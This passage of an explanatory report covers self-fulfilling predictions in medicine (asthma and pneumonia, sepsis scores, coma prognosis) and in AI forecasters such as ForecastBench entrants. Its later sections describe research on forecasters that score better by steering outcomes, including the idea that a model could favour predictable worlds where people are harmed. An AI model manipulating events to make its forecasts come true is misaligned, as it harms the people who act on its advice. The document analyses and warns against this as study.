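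Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that a rule-learning system produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for intensive care, and other causes may have contributed, such as people with asthma seeking help sooner.

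Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care and 20% would die at home. The model learns the 5%, which is correct for the patients in the records because they received intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would choose patients with asthma ahead of most others, and 15 more of every 100 sent home would die than if they had received intensive care. The forecast would be self-defeating, because a low predicted risk would lead doctors to withhold the treatment that had kept the risk low. The hospital could discover the error only if it tracked patients after sending them home, since a database of inpatients, like the one behind these models, would miss anyone who died at home.

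The team avoided that risk by choosing logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, even though its neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Because the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the neural networks almost certainly had too, and nobody could inspect them to see what else they had learned. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the number responsible and change it.

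Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features, and graphs each one. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843 on the same data. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, which the original project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

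According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s neural network had probably learned a similar pattern for chest pain, but the rule-based system had produced no rule about it. A readable model can therefore fail to reveal some errors in a less readable one. Readability also helps only if someone finds the pattern implausible. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but might have accepted an equally misleading rule that matched their expectations.

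Experts can repair the readable model by setting asthma's contribution to zero or making it positive. They cannot determine from the records how large it should be, because the records include no patients whom doctors treated at home. Whether the model needs repair also depends on its purpose. In the lecture slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the original suitable for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under current care, whereas a doctor who may change that care needs to know what would happen after the change.

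### Sepsis: a score that partly reflected doctors' suspicions

Doctors' decisions can also enter a model through its inputs. The readable pneumonia model predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded blood urea result, perhaps because doctors seldom order this test for people who look healthy. This explanation is uncertain because the database coded missing and normal results identically. Evidence of doctors' decisions matters more in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, because doctors often order tests and antibiotics before a patient meets the formal definition.

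Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. The model updates each patient's score several times an hour, and its inputs include antibiotics. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test on 38,455 hospital stays that found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than the company had claimed. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company defined sepsis using billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise.

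Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how the model's accuracy depended on which scores they counted. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They defined a "sign of treatment" as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. For comparison, they built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders.

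| Scores counted | AUC, Epic model | AUC, simple model | Sepsis cases flagged by Epic | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | – | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 0.51 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so it is a poor measure of prediction. The second row is the usual test, but it still counts the model as correct when it flags sepsis that doctors already suspected. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The score rises in response to the antibiotics, and the patient meets the formal criteria at one o'clock. The evaluation counts this as a correct prediction, although the doctor suspected sepsis first. Orders of this kind came before the formal criteria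 in 85% of sepsis cases.

Epic's AUC also fell because any model has less information early in a hospital stay. The simple model's AUC fell by 0.09 between the last two rows, and Epic's by 0.15. If the simple model shows how much accuracy is lost by predicting earlier, only about 0.06 of Epic's fall comes from losing data that reflects doctors' suspicions. This estimate is rough because the two models may depend differently on early data. Kamran and colleagues are still right that the score was no better than chance before doctors acted.

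An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance, which may be partly because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within about five hours, while the others typically stayed for more than three days and so had more time to reach a high score.

A sepsis score that becomes accurate only shortly before a patient meets the formal definition may come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. The choice of definition and time window also helps explain why published AUCs for Epic's first sepsis model range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a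 Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before doctors recognised sepsis. The first version, which more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using in August 2025, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 in the same systems.

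The improvement is large, but the new version triggered alerts during the study that could have affected the results. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient also had organ dysfunction. An alert could therefore lead a doctor to treat a suspected infection in someone whose organs were failing for another reason, and the case would count as a correct prediction of sepsis. The first version ran silently, so its results could not have been inflated this way. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests the effect was small, unless the alerts prevented about as many cases as they added.

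Alerts that prevent sepsis can also make a useful model look inaccurate, as with the cholesterol-lowering drugs described earlier. This probably does not explain the poor results of Epic's first version. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which its use did not lead to faster antibiotics for patients with sepsis, and an alert that does not speed up treatment is unlikely to have prevented many cases. Doctors acting on their own suspicions could still have prevented some cases, and those patients would count as false alarms if the model had given them high scores.

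### Coma: learning from deaths after withdrawal

In the sepsis audit, researchers could use the time of each order to exclude predictions that came after doctors had acted. There is no equivalent solution for patients who die after doctors withdraw life support, because no one can observe whether they would have survived with continued treatment. In *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science*, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2022) reviewed research on machine learning and algorithmic bias with this problem in mind. They warn that machine learning can create self-fulfilling prophecies by letting observational data guide care more systematically. A pessimistic habit at one hospital could then influence decisions wherever doctors use the software.

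The Pittsburgh registry described earlier shows how many outcomes this can affect. Of its 2,391 patients, 867 (36%) died after doctors withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis. Someone training a model on such records has to decide what to do with these deaths:

- **Count them as poor outcomes.** The model then learns doctors' decisions as if they were part of the disease.
- **Leave them out.** The remaining patients probably had better prospects, so the model becomes too optimistic about the sickest patients.
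- **Stop the clock at withdrawal.** The model treats the later outcome as unknown and assumes that these patients would have done as well as similar patients whose treatment continued.

Suppose that 100 patients have identical records. Doctors withdraw treatment from 80 of them, none of whom recover, and 4 of the other 20 recover. Counting all 100 patients gives a 4% chance of recovery, while methods that rely on the 20 who stayed on treatment give about 20%. If doctors had some ability to tell who would recover, the true figure with continued treatment lies between the two. Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, compared several approaches to prediction because of this bias.

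Machine learning can make the bias harder to see. With enough inputs, a model can accurately predict which patients doctors will stop treating. If doctors withdrew treatment sooner from older patients, for example, the model would exaggerate the effect of age on recovery. Testing it at another hospital would not reveal the mistake if doctors there did the same.

Most tests of existing prognostic scores don't account for deaths that occur because doctors withdrew treatment after a pessimistic prognosis. *Predicting neurological outcome in adult patients with cardiac arrest* (Amacher, Blatter and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 publications on three scores, covering about 124,000 patients. Its summary of the studies mentions a restriction on withdrawing treatment for only one cohort, of 297 patients, whose doctors had to continue treatment unless a patient was brain-dead. Many of the other studies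 may have counted deaths that followed a pessimistic prognosis as evidence that the score was accurate.

Researchers have begun to test general-purpose language models on the same task. In 2024, Amacher and other researchers in Basel gave ChatGPT-4 sixteen facts about each of 713 patients treated after cardiac arrest. Its AUC for death in hospital was 0.85, about the same as for three established scores. This is impressive for a system not built for the purpose, but some of the recorded deaths followed decisions to stop treatment. A language model is also trained on medical literature, which contains decades of error rates that are too low because treatment was withdrawn from patients who were expected to do poorly. Its agreement with doctors and older scores is therefore weak evidence that all of them are right.

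Such systems may soon matter more in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, describes AI as increasingly central to prognosis and to decisions about how intensively to treat patients after resuscitation.

### Forecasting the outcome of each treatment

As early as 1997, Cooper and colleagues planned to remedy this problem by building models that would predict each patient's outcome separately for hospital and home treatment. Statisticians now call this prediction under intervention. Nan van Geloven, one of van Amsterdam's co-authors, has developed the idea with other colleagues. The conditional forecasts discussed later for AI forecasters work in a similar way.

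An ordinary model estimates the probability of an outcome among patients with certain features, under whatever care they received. Prediction under intervention estimates what that probability would be if all those patients received a specified treatment. In the invented asthma example, the ordinary model forecasts a 5% risk of death. Prediction under intervention forecasts a 5% risk with intensive care and 20% at home, which makes it clear that these patients should stay in hospital.

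The second number is harder to obtain. A randomised trial could provide it, but Cooper and colleagues pointed out that sending severely ill pneumonia patients home at random would be unethical. Researchers can instead compare records of patients treated in hospital with records of patients treated at home, as Cooper and colleagues intended to do. They must then account for every important reason doctors chose one setting over the other, as in matched studies of withdrawal. If doctors always admit patients with asthma, the records don't show how those patients do at home, so any forecast of that outcome depends on extrapolation.

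The logical case for this remedy is strong because it addresses the question doctors are asking, but there is much less evidence that it improves care. Cooper and colleagues proposed a suitable test, in which only some clinicians would have access to the decision aid. The aid would be useful if more patients went home and they did at least as well as before.

### Keeping some patients outside the loop

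A hold-out group is a set of people whose care the model does not guide. Researchers can update the model using these people's outcomes, which it has not influenced, and so avoid the bias from naive updating.

Scotland's SPARRA score estimates people's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year, and general practitioners can use it to decide who needs extra help. Practitioners already had access to the third version when Liley and other researchers developed the fourth, so the new training data included the effects of any help practitioners had given.

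Suppose 1,000 people each have a 40% risk of admission, and help reduces it to 30%. If everyone received help, a model trained on their outcomes would estimate the risk at 30%. If 100 randomly chosen people instead went without help as a hold-out group, about 40 of them would be admitted, providing an estimate of the risk without help. Help could have prevented about 10 of those admissions.

Liley and other researchers have studied how to balance the possible harm of withholding a risk score from a hold-out group of patients against the benefit of a better model. For a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, they calculated that a hold-out group of about 10,000 people would minimise the number of cases over time. This result comes from a mathematical model, and a health service would still have to persuade patients and doctors that withholding the score was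 fair.

Hold-out groups would help less with coma patients because, as with blinded tests, doctors could still withdraw treatment for other reasons. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests separating decisions that doctors made without AI predictions, and cases in which they continued treatment despite a poor forecast. The second group is more informative because some of the patients in it may recover and prove the forecast wrong, but it has the same selection problem as the matched studies.

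### Monitoring what doctors do

Monitoring is easier to introduce than a hold-out group because doctors can still use the model for every patient. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that hospitals should judge a model by its effects on treatment decisions and patients' outcomes. A hospital therefore needs to record each forecast, what doctors did afterwards and when, and what happened to the patient. It also needs the same information from before it introduced the model.

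For sepsis, a useful record would include when the alert fired, when the patient first received an antibiotic and whether the patient survived. If alerts become less accurate while patients get antibiotics sooner and fewer die, the model may well be helping. The hospital should suspect a harmful self-fulfilling forecast if alerts become more accurate while doctors treat flagged patients less and more of those patients die.

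The sepsis audits show that records of when orders were placed can change researchers' conclusions, since they revealed a weakness that the usual AUC did not show. But monitoring is still a before-and-after comparison, so it cannot rule out other causes of a change in deaths, such as a new drug or a milder flu season.

### What standards and regulators require

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. Researchers who follow it describe any relevant treatments that patients received and how the analysis handled them. This would help a reader notice if researchers had counted deaths after withdrawal of life support as ordinary poor outcomes, but researchers could do so and still comply. The 2026 study of Epic's second model followed TRIPOD+AI.

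PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge the quality of a model's development and the risk of bias in its evaluation. It covers the choice of patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. The original PROBAST included a question about whether the people who determined the outcome knew the patients' predictor values. Keeping those values from them does not help if the treating doctors have already acted on the values, and the grading scale behind the 2006 coma guideline has the same limitation. Neither version of PROBAST requires a trial showing that patients benefit from a model.

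In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many prediction tools as medical devices. The law exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan to update its model if the plan explains how the manufacturer will test the changes. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also encourages manufacturers to monitor performance after release. If the tests measure only accuracy on recent records, a manufacturer could follow its plan and still remove the evidence of harm by retraining the model, as in the radiotherapy example.

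European law addresses the problem more directly. Manufacturers must already monitor medical devices once they are on the market. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Developers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, which the Act calls "feedback loops". These rules were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

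The feedback rule does not cover the whole problem, because a forecast can influence outcomes even if the model never changes after release. If a fixed score leads doctors to stop treating certain patients, the resulting deaths enter the records that another developer may use to train the next model.

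## Studies of AI forecasters: accuracy, influence and the incentive to steer

A hospital prediction model forecasts one or two outcomes for one kind of patient. An AI forecaster uses a general-purpose language model to give probabilities for many kinds of future events, such as elections, wars and interest-rate decisions. A better record gives people more reason to act on its forecasts.

### How an AI forecaster works

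The investment firm Bridgewater built one such system. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, explain how it answers a yes-or-no question:

1. Several copies of a language model, called agents, research the question independently. Each chooses what to search for in the news, reads the results and decides whether to search again.
2. Each agent gives a probability and its reasoning.
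3. A supervisor agent looks for points on which the others disagree and runs more searches to settle them, for example to check a fact or find out how often similar events have happened.
4. The system combines the forecasts into one probability.
5. A statistical correction moves that probability away from 50%.

The system uses several agents because any one of them may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate. Alur and colleagues found that asking a language model to read all the forecasts and choose a final answer worked worse than taking a simple average of them, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The last step is meant to correct for hedging by language models, which may give only 60% to an event with a true probability of 85%.

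### The claim of parity with superforecasters

Much of the debate about how AI forecasters compare with people concerns ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. All its questions are about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training, as Epoch AI points out. Its "market questions" come from sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, where people forecast events or bet on them. Software generates its "dataset questions" from records such as stock prices and economic statistics.

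ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The institute adjusts for question difficulty and converts the result to an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

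The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. An earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best language model, GPT-4.5. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best came from the company Cassi AI, and others included systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

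Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports overall index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each event on a list where every event happened, so both superforecasters and AI systems are far from perfect.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure is 14–16%, so the case for parity is weaker.

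### How good was the human baseline?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, so the AI systems are answering different questions from the ones people answered. The institute adjusts for this difference statistically, but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

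According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters also answered many questions under severe time pressure and did not work in teams, with about eight people forecasting each question. The company normally assigns at least 16, who can discuss the question and update their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making this criticism, but it is reasonable, and the 2024 forecasts probably understate what a well-organised team of superforecasters can do.

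The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no result seems to have appeared by early December. Metaculus has more recent evidence, because it regularly has professional forecasters and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* how a team of the best bots has scored against the professionals, on a scale where zero is a tie.

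| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap was far too small to show that the ten professionals were better forecasters (p = 0.935). Good Judgment had said that Metaculus's professionals led every quarterly contest by a large margin, but that is no longer true. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten, at −12.1.

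Bots are also doing well in open competition. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that bots held first, fourth and fifth place in Metaculus's summer tournament on 20 August, while it was still running. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

Ordinary chatbots are somewhat weaker forecasters than specialised systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that in May 2026 they were approaching the accuracy of the combined forecast of Metaculus's users but were still far behind its professional forecasters. In November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put them about six months behind the specialised systems.

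### Copying the market

A high score on market questions may not reflect independent judgement, because an AI system can look up the market price and repeat it. Good Judgment cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions.

In a forum post, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices they had been given. Of the 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price. None beat the price by more than chance could explain, given the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on these questions is therefore weak evidence that it understands world events better than they do.

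Bridgewater's system seems to add information that isn't already in market prices. On 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market, it was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone. The combination would not have helped if the system had only copied prices.

The *Financial Times* tested a different AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 on. Good Judgment reports that it did about as well as the market, partly because it relied on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at one point below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, so the superforecasters were right to be more confident, but when an event happens, a forecast of 100% beats one of 90% by only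 0.01 on the Brier score.

These tests mostly concern what will happen, but a government often needs to know what will happen *if* it adopts a policy. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Parity on ForecastBench is therefore not a good reason to trust an AI forecaster's advice about which policy to choose.

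### Who uses AI forecasts?

The hospital trials showed that doctors can receive an accurate forecast without changing what they do, so accuracy alone does not show that a forecast has influence. The documented cases of official use of AI forecasters are few and modest.

The Czech National Bank has used machine learning since 2023 to estimate economic growth in the current quarter. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports that the model's average error was 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists, who combined all the bank's models with their own judgement. The model averages 1,000 simple forecasts based on data such as electricity use and truck traffic. It is not a language model, and people still make the final judgement.

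This estimate has little chance to fulfil itself. By the time the model has data on a quarter's electricity use, part of the quarter is over, and a change in interest rates would mostly affect later quarters. A forecast of growth two years ahead would give the bank much more time to change the result.

Investors are interested in AI forecasters too, since Bridgewater built its own, though that isn't evidence that it trades on the forecasts. Alur and colleagues expect that if many investors traded on AI forecasts, markets would react to them, which might make prices harder to predict.

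Some AI-assisted work may already reach governments indirectly. Good Judgment has public and private clients, and it uses AI for tasks from writing questions to drafting reports. It says people always remain involved in its work for clients. It would therefore be hard to tell how much the AI system influenced a client's decision.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) write in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that AI forecasting systems could transform policy making and corporate planning. Alexander is less confident about governments, because it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously, and expects AI safety funders to adopt the systems sooner. Speed and price may matter as much as accuracy. A team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, but an AI system can answer at once, so people could consult it on many decisions for which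 they would never have commissioned a forecast.

### What the Brier score rewards

If AI forecasts do become influential, the way developers score them could matter. Suppose an event has probability *q* and the forecast is *p*. The expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term depends on how unpredictable the event is. It is highest when the event has a 50% chance and zero when the outcome is certain. The second term is the forecaster's error. Usually a forecaster can change only the second term, so the best strategy is to report the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. But if the forecast affects the event, the forecaster can also improve the score by making the event more predictable.

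Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will see the answer, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true, so all three are self-consistent in the sense used earlier. The 80% forecast would come true only precariously.

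The table adds a patient who has a 10% chance of survival with treatment and none without it.

| Case | Forecast | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup succeeds | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Startup succeeds | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Startup succeeds | 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| Patient survives, treatment continues | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Patient survives, treatment continues | 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
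| Patient survives, doctors withdraw treatment | 0% | 0% | 0 |

For the startup, a forecast of 10% or 90% earns a better expected Brier score than one of 80%, and the 10% and 90% forecasts score equally well. The founder would much prefer an 80% chance of success to a 10% chance, but a forecaster that optimized only its score would choose the 10% forecast over the 80% one.

If doctors continue treating a patient with a 10% chance of survival, a forecast of certain death scores slightly worse than an honest forecast of 10%. If doctors stop treatment because of the forecast, the patient dies and the forecast gets a perfect score. It would also get a perfect score for a patient with a 90% chance of survival, provided the doctors trusted it enough to stop treatment.

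The mistaken prognoses in the coma studies could persist without any incentive to steer outcomes. Rewarding a forecaster for its score adds a danger, because the reward can favour forecasts that remove uncertainty by changing the outcome.

### Why the best-scoring forecast may be wrong

In the startup example, the forecaster truthfully predicts what will happen after its announcement. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that we cannot generally expect this. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probability gets the best expected score when the forecast has no influence. For every such rule, there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which a different forecast scores better.

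Suppose a country is at risk of a currency crisis and investors react to a forecast of its likelihood. Each percentage point added to the forecast raises the actual chance of a crisis by a quarter of a point, and each point subtracted lowers it by the same amount. Only a forecast of 30% matches the chance of a crisis once investors have reacted to it.

| Forecast | Actual chance of a crisis | Expected Brier score |
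|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.210 |
| 20% | 27.5% | 0.205 |
| 10% | 25% | 0.210 |

A forecast of 20% gets the best score, even though it is 7.5 percentage points too low. The lower forecast makes a crisis slightly less likely but leaves the government less prepared than it should be.

This improves the forecaster's score because the scoring rule squares the error. If the forecaster lowers its forecast slightly from 30%, the penalty for being wrong is tiny, since the square of a small number is much smaller still. The crisis becomes more predictable roughly in proportion to the change, so the gain is larger than the penalty at first, and the two balance at 20%.

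The starting probability determines whether the forecaster gains by making the crisis less likely. If the self-consistent forecast were 70%, a forecast of 80% would score best and would raise the actual chance of a crisis to 72.5%. The Brier score rewards moving the probability away from 50%, whether or not that benefits anyone.

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a newspaper's AI system that forecasts a bank run, much like the one in Merton's essay. In their formula for how depositors react, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes a run exactly that likely, while a forecast of 100% makes it 94.6% likely. The 100% forecast still has the best expected Brier score of any forecast, at 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10% or 90% (lower is better). A system that optimized only for this score would therefore announce that a run was certain.

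Such errors are not confined to a few contrived cases. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. Changing the scoring rule helps only in part:

- For yes-or-no questions, there are rules that make the error as small as we like, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But they make accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%.
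- For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every case.

The size of the error depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. With the Brier score and a yes-or-no question, if changing the forecast by one percentage point shifts the actual probability by a quarter of a point, the forecast can be wrong by up to 12.5 points. If it shifts the probability by half a point, the maximum is 25. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five outcomes and found that errors of more than 5–10% were common. They generated people's reactions at random, so the simulations cannot show how large the errors would be in real markets or governments.

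These results apply to a forecaster that uses knowledge of how people will react to choose its forecast. If a developer instead keeps updating the forecast to fit the latest outcomes, the forecast can settle at a stable point of the kind described earlier. The forecaster then has no incentive to misreport, but its forecast may still end up at the startup's 10%.

### Training on real outcomes

Whether developers create this incentive depends on when the forecast is made. Chandak and colleagues trained a language model on 52,183 questions that other models had written from news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. The model gives an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. Part of its reward is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better: 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. The rest depends on accuracy alone.

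Under the Brier part of this reward, an honest 90% forecast scores 0.81 on average and an honest 50% forecast scores 0.25, so more predictable events bring higher rewards. But every event had already happened, so the model's answers could not make an election in 2024, for example, more predictable. Training of this kind does not reward steering, because the model can increase its reward only by forecasting better.

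The incentive to steer arises if people see the forecast before the event, their response changes the outcome, and the developer trains the model on that outcome. Suppose a developer publishes forecasts of which companies will go bankrupt, and banks stop lending to those with the worst forecasts. Some of those companies fail because they cannot borrow. If the developer trains the model on the results, the pessimistic forecasts receive a high reward, and the model learns to make more like them. This can happen even if the model has no plan to influence the banks. Training on the results of published rainfall forecasts would not create this incentive, because the forecasts cannot change the weather.

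Choosing between models could have the same effect as training. If a company tried two forecasters with real clients and kept the one with the better Brier score, it might keep the one whose forecasts had done more to bring about the outcomes they predicted.

Training only on past events removes the reward for steering, but does not determine what a model will do once people act on its forecasts. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, point out that historical data contain no examples of the model's forecasts affecting events. A model might learn to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, or it might learn to account for its own influence and choose the forecast that would prove most accurate. It would behave identically in training either way, so the developer could not tell from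 its scores which it had learned.

Hudson and Treutlein think that a model that completely ignores its own influence is unlikely to arise by default. They also warn that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which people are dead or controlled by a hostile AI. To bring about such a world, a system would need far more power over events than any current forecaster is known to have. But a forecaster might also steer a company toward a predictable bankruptcy rather than an uncertain recovery, and for that it would need only readers who trust it.

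Other forecasters can also influence the past outcomes a model learns from, much as doctors' decisions affect the outcomes in hospital records. If a bank failed in 2023 partly because analysts had warned that it would, a model trained on the news may learn the analysts' mistake, even though training does not reward it for causing bank failures.

The case that AI forecasters might steer events rests on proofs, simulations and invented examples, and none of these works documents a deployed forecaster that has done so. ForecastBench would not detect such steering either, because a forecast that caused its own outcome would score well.

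## Which clinical lessons apply to AI forecasters that advise governments and companies

We have no documented case of an AI forecaster fulfilling its own prediction, so we have to judge the risk partly by analogy with medicine. One published forecast helps show which parts of the analogy hold.

### A treaty with a 1% chance

In July 2026, Scott Alexander wrote on the blog Astral Codex Ten that he had asked two AI forecasters about a possible treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement had recently put its money and energy into such a treaty, had an "uh oh" moment when he saw the numbers. He did not lose hope, because he thought the question was unlike those AI forecasters are known to answer well. He also pointed out that AI experts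 have sometimes predicted the future of AI better than superforecasters.

The numbers therefore seem to have changed little. But suppose the movement's funders had believed them. To use invented figures, say that the treaty has a 6% chance if the campaign for it continues and a 1% chance if the campaign collapses. The 1% forecast could then come true as follows:

1. Funders see the forecast and move their money to projects with better odds.
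2. Engineers stop working on the verification technology, so negotiators have no reliable way to check compliance.
3. Officials in each country notice that the campaign has faded and assume that the other government will not agree, so neither side raises the subject.
4. The chance of a treaty falls from 6% to 1%, and the forecast is now accurate.

If no treaty follows, the 1% forecast gets an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001, but that would not show that the forecast was right when the funders read it. Once the campaign has collapsed, the chance of no treaty is 99%, whether continuing the campaign would have raised the chance of a treaty to 6% or made no difference. Even if the campaign had continued, the lack of a treaty would be weak evidence, because an event with a 6% chance fails to happen 94% of the time.

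None of this shows that 1% is too low. The forecast may have been accurate all along, or it might alarm supporters into giving more money, which would make it self-defeating. Even if 1% is accurate, funders deciding whether to continue also need to know how much their money changes the odds and how much the treaty would be worth, just as a decision about life support depends on how the patient values each outcome.

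### How the two settings compare

| Feature | Coma after cardiac arrest | The AI treaty | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's power over the outcome | A medical team can make death almost certain | Funders can weaken the campaign, and either government can block the treaty | Lower for most readers |
| Comparable cases | Many thousands of patients a year | Hardly any | Errors are harder to find |
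| Delay before the outcome | Days for most deaths, months for a full recovery | Years or decades | Errors last longer |
| Does acting destroy the evidence? | Yes, permanently | Mostly, though a campaign can restart | Slightly lower |
| Can the predictor model its readers? | No | Possibly | A new risk |

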